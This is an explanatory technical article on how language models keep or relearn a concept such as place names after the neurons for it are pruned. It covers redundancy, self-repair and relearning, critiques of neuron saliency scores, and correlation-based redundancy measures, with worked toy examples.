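# How pruned neurons' functions are taken over by other neurons in language models

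## Neurons, concepts and three ways a lost function can survive

Pruning a neural network means deleting parts of it, usually by setting their weights to zero. Engineers prune models to make them smaller and cheaper to run. Researchers who study the inner workings of language models also prune them to learn what a part does or to remove an unwanted ability. They find the neurons that respond to a concept, such as place names, prune them, and test what the model can still do.

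Language models often keep an ability after the neurons that support it are pruned, or regain it after a little more training. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) cut the half of a small model's neurons that responded most strongly to place names. A few passes of retraining restored most of the lost performance, and neurons that had survived the cut now responded to place names. These neurons may have taken over the lost work, but the recovered score is not enough to establish this, because a model can reach it in several ways. Anyone who wants a concept to stay removed needs to know which of them occurred.

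### Inside a transformer

The models in question are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector, a list of numbers (768 of them in BERT-base, a language model that Google released in 2018). The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between tokens. It consists of several heads that run side by side; each head reads from the vectors of some tokens and adds the result to the vector of another. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) handles one token at a time, in two steps:

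h = φ(W₁x + b₁)

m = W₂h + b₂

Here x is the vector that the MLP reads, W₁ and W₂ are tables of learned weights, b₁ and b₂ are learned constants called biases, and φ is a function that acts on each number separately, letting positive values through and suppressing negative ones. The list h is typically four times as long as x (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*).

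Neither part overwrites the token's vector. Both add to it, so that after layer i the vector is

rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ

where aᵢ is the attention output and mᵢ the MLP output. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Whatever a component adds stays there for every later component to read, unless one of them subtracts it again. After the last layer the model turns the vector into scores, called logits, for the possible next tokens or, in a model that labels words, for the possible labels.

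Transformers also normalise the vector, rescaling it to a standard size. GPT-2 does this before each component takes it as input, and BERT does it after each addition. Removing one component's output usually makes the vector shorter, so the model divides it by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that this effect alone can offset part of the damage.

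The word "neuron" has two meanings in this literature. It can mean one coordinate of a layer's output, such as number 308 of the 768. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) uses it in this broad sense, for a single dimension of any component's output. It can also mean one entry of h, a hidden unit inside an MLP, as in *Emergent Specialization* (2025). A hidden unit is a small calculation with its own weights, so cutting it removes one contribution to the running sum. A coordinate of a layer's output is a position in that sum, and every earlier head and MLP may have added something to it, so cutting it blocks that position for every component that uses it.

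There is also less reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything. Elhage and colleagues point out that if the residual stream were rotated, along with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, each coordinate would hold a different mixture but the model would behave exactly as before. Hidden units can't be rotated this way because the function φ acts on each one separately. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) gives this as the reason hidden units are more likely to be individually meaningful, though it allows that quirks of training may align features with coordinates anyway. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on a test of subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, accounting for the model's choices took about a hundred times fewer hidden units than coordinates of the MLPs' outputs.

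The numbering of the neurons that Lo and colleagues pruned suggests that they are coordinates of layer outputs. Lo and colleagues place neuron 4148 of DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, in layer 5. That fits if the input vectors count as layer 0 and every layer has 768 neurons, because layer 5 then contains neurons 3840 to 4607. If the numbering counted MLP hidden units instead, with four times as many per layer, neuron 4148 would be in the second MLP.

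### Cutting a neuron and measuring the damage

A concept here is a labelled class of tokens. Sajjad and colleagues give words ending in "-ed" and names of cities as examples.

Pruning multiplies the weight matrix, entry by entry, by a mask of ones and zeros. The change is permanent, and training can continue afterwards. Ablation leaves the weights unchanged and replaces a component's output while the model runs. Its effect depends on the replacement value. Suppose a hidden unit outputs 3.4 on place names and 2.9 on other tokens, and one token in five is a place name, so its average output is 3.0. Zero ablation sets the output to 0, mean ablation sets it to 3.0, and resample ablation sets it to the unit's value on another, randomly chosen text, which is usually 2.9 and sometimes 3.4.

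All of these erase the link between the unit's output and the current token. Zero ablation also removes the steady 3.0 that later layers had come to depend on. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) makes the same distinction for attention heads, with zero ablation removing both the average and the variation around it, and mean ablation removing only the variation. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) prefers mean and resample ablation because zero is an arbitrary value that can push a model into states that never occur in ordinary use. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), the mean is estimated separately for each position in the text, from 20,000 samples.

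Pruning a neuron acts like zero ablation, and is equivalent to it if the neuron's bias is also removed. A score measured just after pruning therefore reflects the loss of both the concept and the neuron's constant average output. Training can restore that constant by adjusting one bias, without relearning anything about place names, and this may account for part of any later recovery.

The retraining in these experiments is usually fine-tuning, in which a model that has already learned from a large body of text is trained further on a smaller labelled set for one task. A common task is named entity recognition, which means marking the names in a text and labelling each by type. In "U.N. official Ekeus heads for Baghdad", "U.N." is an organisation, "Ekeus" is a person and "Baghdad" is a location. *Introduction to the CoNLL-2003 Shared Task*, by Tjong Kim Sang and De Meulder, describes the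 dataset that Lo and colleagues used, which has those three types and a fourth for miscellaneous names. An answer counts only if it matches the whole name, so "York" for "New York" is wrong.

Precision is the share of the model's answers that are correct. Recall is the share of the names in the text that the model found. F1 combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a text contains 10 place names, and a model marks 8 phrases as places, 6 of them correctly. Its precision is 6/8 = 0.75, its recall is 6/10 = 0.60, and its F1 is (2 × 0.75 × 0.60)/(0.75 + 0.60), or about 0.67. If after pruning it marks only 2 phrases, both correctly, precision rises to 1.00 and recall falls to 0.20. Their plain average is 0.60, but F1 is about 0.33, because F1 is low whenever either precision or recall is low.

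### One cut, three kinds of survival

A function can survive the removal of neurons through redundancy, self-repair or relearning. Redundancy means that several neurons already held the same information before the removal. In self-repair, later components change their behavior and offset part of an ablation's effect, while all weights stay fixed. This happens the next time the model runs. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports such compensation after coarse rounding of the weights too, so self-repair does not require deleting a component. Relearning is recovery through further training.

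A network with two units is enough to show all of them. Let x be 1 for a place name and 0 for any other token. Unit A copies x. Unit B reads both x and A's output, and computes

B = p·x − q·A

The network's score is A + B, and it labels a token as a place if the score exceeds 0.5. We then remove A. If retraining is needed, each step adds 0.25 to p while place names score below 1, and changes nothing else. The table gives the values for a place name under three settings of p and q.

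| | p, q at the start | B's output, intact | Score, intact | Score, A cut | Score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | 1, 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Self-repair | 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Relearning | 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With redundancy, B already copies x before A is pruned and continues to do so afterward. With self-repair, A's output cancels x inside B, so B stays inactive until A is pruned. With relearning, B initially has no connection to x, so the network misses every place name after pruning until four steps of training build the connection. Other tokens score 0 throughout. All three networks finish with an F1 of 1.00, so a researcher who tests them only at the end cannot tell them apart.

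If the networks are tested right after the cut, before any retraining, only the relearning network fails. The other two can be told apart by keeping A cut and holding B at the output it had in the intact network. The redundant network still scores 1, but the self-repairing network drops to 0 because its recovery depended on B changing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses this freezing test on backup attention heads in GPT-2 small. It also proves that measurements of single components in the undamaged model can fail to distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. The table illustrates this result, since B outputs 0 on every token in both the self-repairing and relearning networks until A is cut.

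Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that apparent self-repair often comes from a component that was already opposing the removed signal and now has nothing left to oppose. If p is 0 and q is 0.4, B opposes A, and the intact score on a place name is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. Cutting A brings the score to 0, a fall of 0.6, although A was contributing 1. By Rushing and Nanda's measure, which compares the change in the final score with the change in the removed component's own contribution, the network has repaired 0.4 of the loss. Yet the network no longer recognises place names, and B has not taken over any of A's function.

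A large model may fit more than one row of the table. It could keep some of its score through redundancy and a little more through self-repair, then recover the rest in training.

### What counts as a replacement

"Took over" is a causal claim, so it needs a causal test. A surviving component, or group of components, is a functional replacement for a removed one if cutting it from the recovered model destroys the ability that had survived or come back, while cutting it from the intact model does much less harm. B passes this test in all three networks in the table. Place names still score at least 1 when B is cut from the intact network, but they score 0 when B is cut after A. The comparison with the intact model excludes components that the task needed all along, such as whatever supplies x to the two units.

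Two controls make the test more convincing. Removing almost anything from a model does some damage, so Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compare each removal with the removal of the same number of randomly chosen components of the same types, and count only the difference. They also measured the effect on other tasks. Removing the attention heads and whole MLPs that mattered for one task harmed performance on unrelated tasks about as much. The damage was far more specific with individual hidden units, where removing a task's own units lowered its accuracy by 27 to 29 percentage points more than removing another task's units did. Removing a supposed replacement for place-name neurons should likewise hurt performance on place names in particular. A negative result is harder to interpret because another backup may compensate for the second removal, so researchers may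 have to remove candidates in groups.

A neuron that merely responds to the concept does not meet this standard. For example, the toy network could have another unit, C, that also copies x but feeds a different output, which controls capitalization. C would be active on every place name and nothing else. After relearning, its activity would be identical to B's, so any score based on activity would rank the two equally. Cutting B would destroy the recovered ability, but cutting C would not change the place-name score.

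The same gap exists in trained models. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, ranked the coordinates of word vectors in a multilingual BERT by how much they revealed about grammatical attributes such as number and gender, then altered the top-ranked ones and observed how the model's predictions changed. The information that neurons encoded only partly overlapped with the information that the model used, and the rankings that were best for reading an attribute from the neurons were not the best for finding neurons that the model relied on. Lo and colleagues identified the neurons that had acquired the pruned concept by how they responded to the concept's tokens, but did not prune those neurons to test whether the model would lose the recovered ability.

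## Neuron saliency: scoring how strongly a neuron responds to a concept

Lo and colleagues scored each neuron by how strongly it responds to place names, a measure called saliency. They used these scores to choose which neurons to prune and to find the ones that responded to place names after retraining. They computed saliency with the probeless method, which Antverg and Belinkov introduced as a quick alternative to training a classifier, or probe, on the neurons' activations.

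### The probeless method

The method starts from text in which every token is labelled. Lo and colleagues used part of BERT ConceptNet, a dataset of 1.7 million tokens labelled with 219 concepts. They ran the model on this text and used NeuroX, an open-source toolkit, to record each neuron's activation on each token. For standard transformers, NeuroX reads the output of each layer (Dalvi, Sajjad and Durrani, 2023, *NeuroX Library for Neuron Analysis of Deep NLP Models*). When the model splits a word into pieces, NeuroX gives the word a single activation by taking that of the first or last piece or by averaging them all.

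The next step is to average. For each label z, let q(z) be the list of all neurons' average activations on tokens with that label. The score for concept z is

r(z) = Σ |q(z) − q(z′)|, summed over every other label z′

with the subtraction and the absolute value applied to each neuron separately. Sorting the neurons by r(z), largest first, gives the ranking.

Antverg and Belinkov's original formula sums over all pairs of labels, so it scores a neuron for a whole attribute, such as grammatical gender. Lo and colleagues hold z fixed to get a score for one concept. They also used only two labels, "location" and "anything else", so r is the absolute difference between two averages. With more labels, the sum can be misleading. A neuron that averages 2 on place names, 2 on ordinary words and 0 on person names scores 0 + 2 = 2 for places, although it only distinguishes person names from the rest.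 A neuron that averages 1 on place names and 0 on everything else also scores 2.

Even with two labels, the neuron at the top of the list need not be the one that separates the concept best. Here are three invented neurons, each with its activations on four place names and four other words:

| | On place names | On other words | Averages | Score r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 9, −3, 12, −2 | 6, −8, 7, −1 | 4 and 1 | 3 |
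| Neuron 2 | −2.1, −1.9, −2.0, −2.0 | 0.1, −0.1, 0, 0 | −2 and 0 | 2 |
| Neuron 3 | 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.1, −0.1, 0, 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 |

Neuron 1 ranks first, but no cutoff on its activation sorts more than six of the eight words correctly. A cutoff of 0.5 on neuron 3 sorts all eight. Dividing each difference by the typical spread of activations within each group of words (their standard deviation) gives about 0.5 for neuron 1, about 28 for neuron 2 and about 14 for neuron 3, which puts neuron 1 last.

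Lo and colleagues chose the method partly because it copes with noisy activations. The score is stable because it averages over thousands of tokens, but it isn't adjusted for the spread of the activations or for some neurons having larger values than others. This matters more in their experiments than in the original ones, because Antverg and Belinkov ranked the 768 neurons of one layer at a time, whereas Lo and colleagues ranked the neurons of all layers together. If one layer's activations are generally larger, its neurons will tend to rank higher for every concept.

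The absolute value also discards the sign of the response. Neuron 2's activation falls on place names, and its score would be the same if it rose by the same amount. *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models* (Fan, Dalvi and colleagues, 2023) writes the probeless score without the absolute value, which would drop neuron 2 to the bottom of the list. Ignoring the sign is reasonable for finding information, since a later layer can use a drop in activation as easily as a rise. But a salient neuron may not be active on the concept, and a neuron could reverse its response during retraining without changing its saliency.

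Lo and colleagues checked their scores by listing, for a few neurons, the five tokens that accounted for most of the variation in the neuron's activation. The lists matched the scores only loosely. Neuron 4427 of DistilBERT, with a saliency of 0.810, had "Lithuanian", "Australian" and "Malaysian" among its five. Neuron 4819, with the maximum saliency of 1.000, had "Outback", "Burger", "Fords", "Alignment" and "Universe". Both lists can still describe their neurons correctly, because a few extreme tokens need not resemble the tokens that move the average activation.

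### From differences to ranks

Lo and colleagues cut the sorted list into groups of 100 neurons and gave every neuron in a group the same saliency score, based on the group's position, so the scores they report are not values of r. Neurons in the top group score 1.0. If there are K groups and the scores are evenly spaced, neurons in the kth group from the bottom score k/K.

This conversion discards the size of the differences. The top 100 neurons score 1.0 whether they separate place names from other words sharply or hardly at all. Even for a "concept" made of randomly picked words, 100 neurons would score 1.0.

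It also fixes the average. With equal groups, the mean score over all ranked neurons is

(1/K + 2/K + … + K/K) / K = (K + 1) / 2K

which is slightly more than one half. DistilBERT has 7 × 768 = 5,376 neurons if its input vectors count as a layer. That makes 54 groups, the last one incomplete, and a mean of 0.51 for any concept at any stage of training. One layer's average can therefore rise only if another layer's falls.

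In a model with two layers of 300 neurons each, the six groups score 1/6, 2/6 and so on up to 1. Suppose the later layer holds the top three groups, so its average is 0.83 and the earlier layer's is 0.33. If further training then wipes out the later layer's response to place names but leaves the earlier layer unchanged, the two averages swap, and the concept appears to have moved to the earlier layer.

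Pruning also shifts the scores. A pruned neuron gives the same output on every token, so its r is 0 and it drops to the bottom of the list. If researchers prune half of the neurons but keep them in the ranking, the remaining neurons fill the top half. They then all score above 0.5 and average about 0.75, even before any retraining.

The published scores suggest that this happened. In an experiment on person names, layers 5 and 6 of DistilBERT had the highest average saliencies before pruning, 0.559 and 0.610. After pruning and retraining, the averages for layers 3 to 6 were 0.759, 0.797, 0.797 and 0.872. For the place-name experiment, Lo and colleagues list saliencies for samples of neurons from layers 1 to 6 after retraining, and all of them lie between 0.564 and 0.829. A score above 0.5 in a retrained model is therefore not evidence that a neuron has gained the concept. The ranking of the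 remaining neurons is more informative, and the change in r itself would be too.

A second measure in the same paper has a similar limit. For each layer, Lo and colleagues report what they describe as the percentage of the layer's neurons with a saliency above 0.5. But these percentages add up to 100 across the layers, so they must be each layer's share of all the salient neurons in the model. One layer's share can therefore rise only if the share of at least one other layer falls.

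### Scores from probes, gradients and ablation

The main alternative to probeless within NeuroX is a linear probe, a classifier that predicts a token's label from a weighted sum of the neurons' activations. A neuron's score is the absolute size of its weight. Because training fits all the weights together, each score depends on which other neurons are available. If two neurons carry exactly the same signal, probeless ranks them equally, but a probe with an L1 penalty may put all the weight on one and none on the other, because L1 penalizes the total absolute size of the weights and pushes most of them to zero. An L2 penalty penalizes the squares of the weights, so it splits the weight evenly between the two neurons. A search for possible replacements that relies on probe scores can therefore miss an exact duplicate of the top neuron, since the duplicate's score may be zero.

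Neither method takes into account what later layers do with a neuron's output. Gradient scores do. The gradient ∂F/∂h is the rate at which some output F, such as the log-probability of the model's answer, changes as a neuron's activation h changes. A first-order Taylor approximation uses it to estimate the effect of setting the neuron to zero:

F(0) ≈ F(h) − h · ∂F/∂h

The size of the last term is the neuron's score. One forward pass and one backward pass give the scores for all neurons. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) uses this score to find groups of MLP hidden units that work together in Llama-3.1-8B.

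A variant called attribution patching compares two inputs, such as one sentence with "key" and another with "keys", and replaces h in the last term with the difference between the neuron's two activations. As *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a neuron scores highly only if its activation differs between the inputs and the model's prediction is sensitive to that difference. An activity-based score cannot distinguish the toy network's capitalization unit from the unit that produces the place-name output, but the capitalization unit's gradient score for that output would therefore be zero.

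The approximation fails where the output has levelled off. Suppose F rises from 0 to 1 as h goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. If h is 3, the gradient is zero, so the score is zero, yet removing the neuron takes F from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient at several points between 0 and h. The average here is 1/3, and multiplying it by 3 gives the correct score of 1. Arora and colleagues used ten backward runs for each integrated-gradients estimate. They got better results with a single backward run using RelP, which treats the model's nonlinear steps as linear during that run. About 200 hidden units chosen by RelP were enough to reproduce Llama 3.1 8B's behavior on subject-verb agreement almost completely.

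Tests of gradient scores against other evidence have had mixed results. Shilov and colleagues checked how many of the 28 hidden units that an earlier study had linked to addition were among the 40 with the highest gradient scores in the same layer. They found 17 of the 28 on plain addition problems, and 14 of the 15 that the earlier study had linked to questions about weekdays. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (Mishra, 2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.65 between gradient estimates for single neurons and the true effects of ablating them, too low to pass the paper's own validation check. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) recommends starting with gradients when there are many candidates, and says researchers typically follow them with a causal test.

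Single ablation, which means ablating one neuron at a time, is such a test. Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, define the score for neuron j as

Δ(j) = average of [log p(y | x) − log p(y | x, with neuron j set to 0)]

where y is the correct answer to prompt x. Nothing here is an approximation, but the model has to run again for every neuron, and the effects are often too small to measure. Mishra ablated hidden units in a model with 1.5 billion parameters while it solved grade-school math problems. The median effect of removing one unit was about a quarter of the smallest effect that the setup could detect. Rankings of single units from two halves of the data were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.06. For groups of 100 units the correlation was 0.78. Adding up the individual effects did not help either. For all 50 groups tested,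 the sum predicted that removing the group would improve the model's predictions, and in 45 of them removal made the predictions worse.

Those figures describe typical units in one model on one kind of problem, but some individual units matter a great deal. In Llama-3.1-8B, Shilov and colleagues found seven hidden units involved in copying a name from earlier in the text. They first removed almost all the other hidden units in the same layers. When they also removed one of the seven, the KL divergence rose from 0.05 to 7.37. KL divergence measures how far the model's predictions have moved from the original ones.

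Another group from the same study shows a different problem with single ablation. It consists of six hidden units that make the model choose a word starting with a vowel after "an". With almost all the other hidden units in their layers removed, the divergence was 0.06 when all six units were present and 4.56 when none were. It was 0.68 with only the strongest unit present, but removing that unit and keeping the other five left it between 0.06 and 0.07. Single ablation would score this unit at about zero, because the other five compensate for its removal.

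The choice between zero and mean ablation seems to matter less for groups of neurons than for the single constant-output unit described earlier. Li and Subramani removed sets of hidden units selected by gradient-based scores. The accuracy drops from zero and mean ablation had correlations of 0.80 to 0.98.

### Encoding a concept and using it

Probeless and probes measure what a neuron encodes, or what an observer could learn about the label from its activation, while gradients and ablation measure what the model uses. Antverg and Belinkov compared encoding and use for three neuron rankings: probeless, a linear probe, and a Gaussian probe, which assumes activations follow bell curves and picks neurons one at a time.

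They measured encoding by training a classifier on only the top-ranked neurons. Probeless usually did worse than the other two methods on this test, but the test was unreliable. In some cases, a classifier given random neurons, or even the lowest-ranked ones, was more accurate than another classifier given the neurons that its own method ranked highest. Fan and colleagues saw the same problem in BERT. A classifier trained to distinguish words of one part of speech from an equal number of other words was 92% accurate with the top 30 probeless neurons and 81% accurate with 30 random ones. With 100 neurons, the gap narrowed to 96% versus 92%.

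To measure how much the model uses the selected neurons, Antverg and Belinkov shifted them from their average for one label toward their average for another, such as from masculine to feminine. They counted how often the model produced the same word in its other form. Probeless usually did best by this measure. On Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting 50 neurons selected by probeless changed the word's gender and nothing else in 37% of cases. The linear probe's ranking reached 29% with 50 neurons, and the Gaussian ranking reached 25% with 80. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that probeless tends to select neurons that the model uses.

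That conclusion needs some caution because the test favors probeless. The intervention moves each neuron in proportion to the difference between its averages for the two labels. Probeless ranks neurons by this same difference, so it selects the ones that the intervention moves furthest. Changing the neurons it selected also caused more errors of other kinds than changing those selected by the two probes.

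Antverg and Belinkov also tried zeroing the selected neurons, as pruning would, with little effect. Zeroing the same 50 neurons for Spanish gender caused errors in 1% of cases, none of which changed the gender. In most settings they could zero 200 to 400 of a layer's 768 neurons without affecting the output. In some, zeroing the lowest-ranked neurons changed the attribute more successfully than zeroing the highest-ranked ones. The evidence that probeless finds neurons the model uses therefore comes from shifting them and does not carry over to removing them. Lo and colleagues did see performance collapse in DistilBERT when they pruned the top half of the neurons across all layers at once, but their own comparison in DistilGPT2 shows that pruning that many neurons does damage even when they are chosen at random.

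Other evidence suggests that selective neurons do matter more than average. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examined words with two meanings and the neurons whose activations distinguish them. In models with up to 345 million parameters, ablating these neurons changed the predictions three to five times as much as ablating the same number of neurons that were chosen at random or did not distinguish the meanings. In GPT-2, ablating the neurons for one meaning made sentences with that meaning harder to predict but barely affected predictions of sentences with the other meaning. The ratio fell to between 1.2 and 2.1 in models with 12 to 13 billion parameters, and the effects were small in absolute terms at every model size.

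Selectivity is thus a fair guide to which groups of neurons the model uses but a poor guide to which individual neuron it uses. Kadir and colleagues studied individual neurons, which they defined as single dimensions of an attention head's output, in five models that had to copy a domain name or an IP address from the prompt. They ranked each neuron by the effect of ablating it alone, and separately by how much its activation reveals about whether the prompt is such a task. The two rankings had the same top neuron in only one model. In three models the top neurons were different but in the same head, and in the remaining model they were in different heads. Some of this disagreement may be due to chance, since each result comes from a single run and several neurons may be nearly tied.

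Kadir and colleagues also found that a neuron's response can depend heavily on the text. In one model, Qwen3.5-9B, a detector based on a single neuron separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly on data from the original source but did worse than chance on data from another source. This dependence could also affect Lo and colleagues' use of saliency, because they scored neurons on sentences from BERT ConceptNet but measured performance on news text from CoNLL-2003.

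### What agreement between rankings can show

Nobody has a list of the true place-name neurons to check a ranking against, so Fan and colleagues compared rankings with each other. They hypothesized that neurons found by several methods are more informative. They applied six methods to each layer of BERT, RoBERTa and the multilingual model XLM-R separately. The methods were probeless, the Gaussian probe, three linear probes (one with an L1 penalty, one with an L2 penalty and one with both), and a method that measures how much a neuron's high activations overlap with the concept's tokens.

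Probeless agreed most with the other methods. In one comparison, it shared 66% of its top neurons with the probe that combines the L1 and L2 penalties and 55% with the L1 probe, where a random selection would share less than 3%. The L2 probe shared at most 29% with any other method. In the last layer, the L1 and combined probes agreed much less with the other methods, while Probeless's agreement fell less.

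Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a group of similar methods can outvote a better one. Another limit matters for pruning. All six methods use only activations and labels, so a neuron can get every vote for encoding a concept even if the model makes no use of that encoding. NeuroX had the same gap in 2023. Dalvi and colleagues noted that most of its methods were correlational and listed gradient-type scores among their plans.

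Lo and colleagues repeated their analysis with a linear probe in place of probeless. They report that the numbers varied by less than 1% and the overall trend stayed the same, so their results do not depend on which of the two methods is used. This agreement is much closer than the 66% overlap that Fan and colleagues found at the top of the rankings.

The likely reason is that the results are coarse. Their main measures are averages and shares for whole layers, which would stay the same if one shuffled the saliency scores among the neurons in each layer. Agreement at this level cannot show that the two methods pick out the same neurons. It also cannot show that the model uses the neurons they pick, because both methods measure what neurons encode. A comparison with gradient or ablation scores would have tested whether the model uses them, though even those scores can miss a backup component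 when researchers compute them only on the intact model.

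## Redundancy: whether other neurons already hold the lost information

When a model keeps an ability after pruning, the simplest explanation is redundancy, which researchers can measure in the intact model. But the model may also keep the ability because the task never used the removed neurons, and many published figures for "redundant" neurons count both redundant and unused neurons.

### Four reasons a neuron can be removable

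A neuron is redundant with a set of other neurons to the extent that their activations predict its own. The usual measure for linear prediction is R², which runs from 0 to 1 and gives the share of the neuron's variance that the best weighted sum of the others' activations reproduces.

If another neuron has the same activation on every token, it is a duplicate and R² is 1. If it is only partly correlated, R² is the square of the correlation. The information can also be spread over many neurons. Suppose a neuron's activation is one third of the sum of the activations of nine independent neurons, each with a variance of 1. Its correlation with each of them is 1/3, so any one of them reproduces only a ninth of its variance, but all nine together reproduce it exactly. A search that compares neurons in pairs would miss this redundancy.

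An irrelevant neuron, whose signal the task does not need, may have an R² of 0, meaning that nothing else carries that signal. *Skip-It?* (2025) makes a similar distinction for whole layers. A layer is informationally redundant if its output adds little information to the previous layer's output, and functionally redundant if performance hardly depends on it. Such a neuron is only functionally redundant.

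### Correlated neurons in BERT and XLNet

The best-known figures come from *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models* (2020). Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues studied BERT-base and XLNet-base, which are small by today's standards. They counted each coordinate of a layer's output as a neuron, which gave 9,984 neurons per model (13 layers of 768, counting the input vectors as a layer).

They ran each model on about 44,000 tokens of text and computed the correlation ρ between every pair of neurons. They then grouped the neurons by hierarchical clustering, using 1 − |ρ| as the distance between two neurons and a threshold to limit the distance between neurons in the same cluster. They kept one random neuron from each cluster and trained new classifiers on these neurons for a range of language tasks. At a threshold of 0.7, they could discard 85% of BERT's neurons and 92% of XLNet's without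 lowering the average accuracy.

A threshold of 0.7 is loose because it lets neurons share a cluster when their correlation is only about 0.3, which means that one accounts for just 9% of the other's variance. Most of the discarded neurons may therefore not have had a close copy. A more ordinary reason accuracy held up is that the remaining 15% of BERT's neurons still amounts to about 1,500, almost two full layers. Dalvi and colleagues found that on some word-labelling tasks, up to 11 of BERT's 13 layers, each used alone, came within 1% of the accuracy of all 13 combined.

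At a stricter threshold of 0.3, about 95% of the clusters contained only neurons from the same layer or adjacent ones. The residual stream probably explains part of this. Coordinate 308 of layer 5 is coordinate 308 of layer 4 plus whatever layer 5 added, rescaled, so the two should be correlated. A classifier trained on all layers at once can use either copy, but layer 6 of BERT takes only the output of layer 5 as input. If someone prunes coordinate 308 from that output, layer 6 can't use the copy in layer 4 unless layer 5 has also written the information to another coordinate.

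To measure redundancy for a task, Dalvi and colleagues trained a linear classifier on all 9,984 neurons, ranked the neurons by their weights, and looked for the smallest top-ranked set that kept at least 97% of the full classifier's performance. For BERT, this set contained 290 neurons for labelling parts of speech, 750 for dividing sentences into phrases, 30 for judging sentiment and 10 for recognising duplicate questions. Even 750 is less than 8% of the total, so they concluded that at least 92% of the neurons are redundant for any one of these tasks. They acknowledge that the 92% includes irrelevant neurons, and their method cannot measure how many are copies.

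Both tests left the model intact, so the kept neurons had their normal activations, which the model had computed using the discarded ones. The results show that a small set of neurons contains enough information for a new classifier, but not that BERT would still work without the rest.

### How well a correlated neuron can stand in

Suppose a later unit computes y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from two neurons whose activations have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. We delete x₁ and give x₂ a new weight v. The average squared error in y is

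E(v) = w₁² + 2ρw₁(w₂ − v) + (w₂ − v)²

This is smallest when its derivative with respect to v is zero, which gives

v = w₂ + ρw₁

and leaves an error of

E = w₁²(1 − ρ²)

If the weight on x₂ stays at w₂, the error is w₁², however strong the correlation.

| Correlation ρ | Best new weight on x₂ | Error left | Share of the error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | w₂ + w₁ | 0 | 100% |
| 0.9 | w₂ + 0.9w₁ | 0.19w₁² | 81% |
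| 0.3 | w₂ + 0.3w₁ | 0.91w₁² | 9% |

The benefit depends on the square of the correlation ρ, so it shrinks quickly as the correlation weakens. A negative correlation is as useful as an equally strong positive one, because the new weight can subtract instead of add.

Even a correlation of 0.9 does not guarantee that a concept has a copy. Let c be a place-name signal with variance 1 that is independent of x₂, and let

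x₁ = 0.9x₂ + 0.436c

The correlation between x₁ and x₂ is 0.9, so x₂ can reproduce 81% of the variance of x₁. The remaining 19% contains all of the place-name signal. A place-name neuron can therefore be highly correlated, over all tokens, with a neuron that carries no information about place names. Dalvi and colleagues used correlations of this kind for clustering.

Optimal Brain Surgeon, a pruning method that Hassibi and Stork introduced in the early 1990s, extends the two-neuron calculation to any number of weights. Let H be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the error with respect to the weights. *Compressing Language Models for Specialized Domains* (2025) gives the cost of deleting weight wₘ, and the best accompanying change to all the weights, as

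εₘ = ½ · wₘ² / [H⁻¹]ₘₘ

δₘ = −(wₘ / [H⁻¹]ₘₘ) · (column m of H⁻¹)

The method deletes the weight whose removal increases the error least, applies the corresponding change to the weights and repeats. When the error is the squared difference in one layer's output, H depends only on the layer's inputs. In the example with two neurons, H has 2 on its diagonal and 2ρ elsewhere, so [H⁻¹]₁₁ is 1/(2(1 − ρ²)). The formulas then give an error increase of w₁²(1 − ρ²) and changes of −w₁ to the first weight and ρw₁ to the second, as before. According to *Effective pruning of task-trained recurrent neural networks using noisy fluctuations* (2026), the update "redistributes the pruned drive onto correlated surviving inputs".

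An older method, Optimal Brain Damage, uses only the diagonal of H. *The LLM Surgeon* (2023) shows that this treats the weights as independent. The error from deleting w₁ is then w₁² for every value of ρ, and the other weights do not change. According to *An Overview of Neural Network Compression* (2020), Hassibi and colleagues found that leaving out the off-diagonal terms made pruning less accurate. Optimal Brain Damage would keep a large weight on a duplicated neuron, while Optimal Brain Surgeon would delete it without increasing the error.

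### A copy helps only if later weights use it

Suppose x₂ is an exact duplicate of x₁, but the later unit has weights w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. Deleting x₁ reduces the output to zero, even though x₂ still holds all the information. Changing w₂ to 1 restores the output. If both weights were 0.5, deleting x₁ would halve the output, which may or may not be enough for a correct answer.

A redundant neuron immediately makes up for a loss only to the extent that later weights already use its output. Further compensation requires changing the weights, for example by fine-tuning. Some of the recovery in retraining experiments may come from later layers starting to use copies that existed before pruning, which is a much smaller change than learning to recognise place names again.

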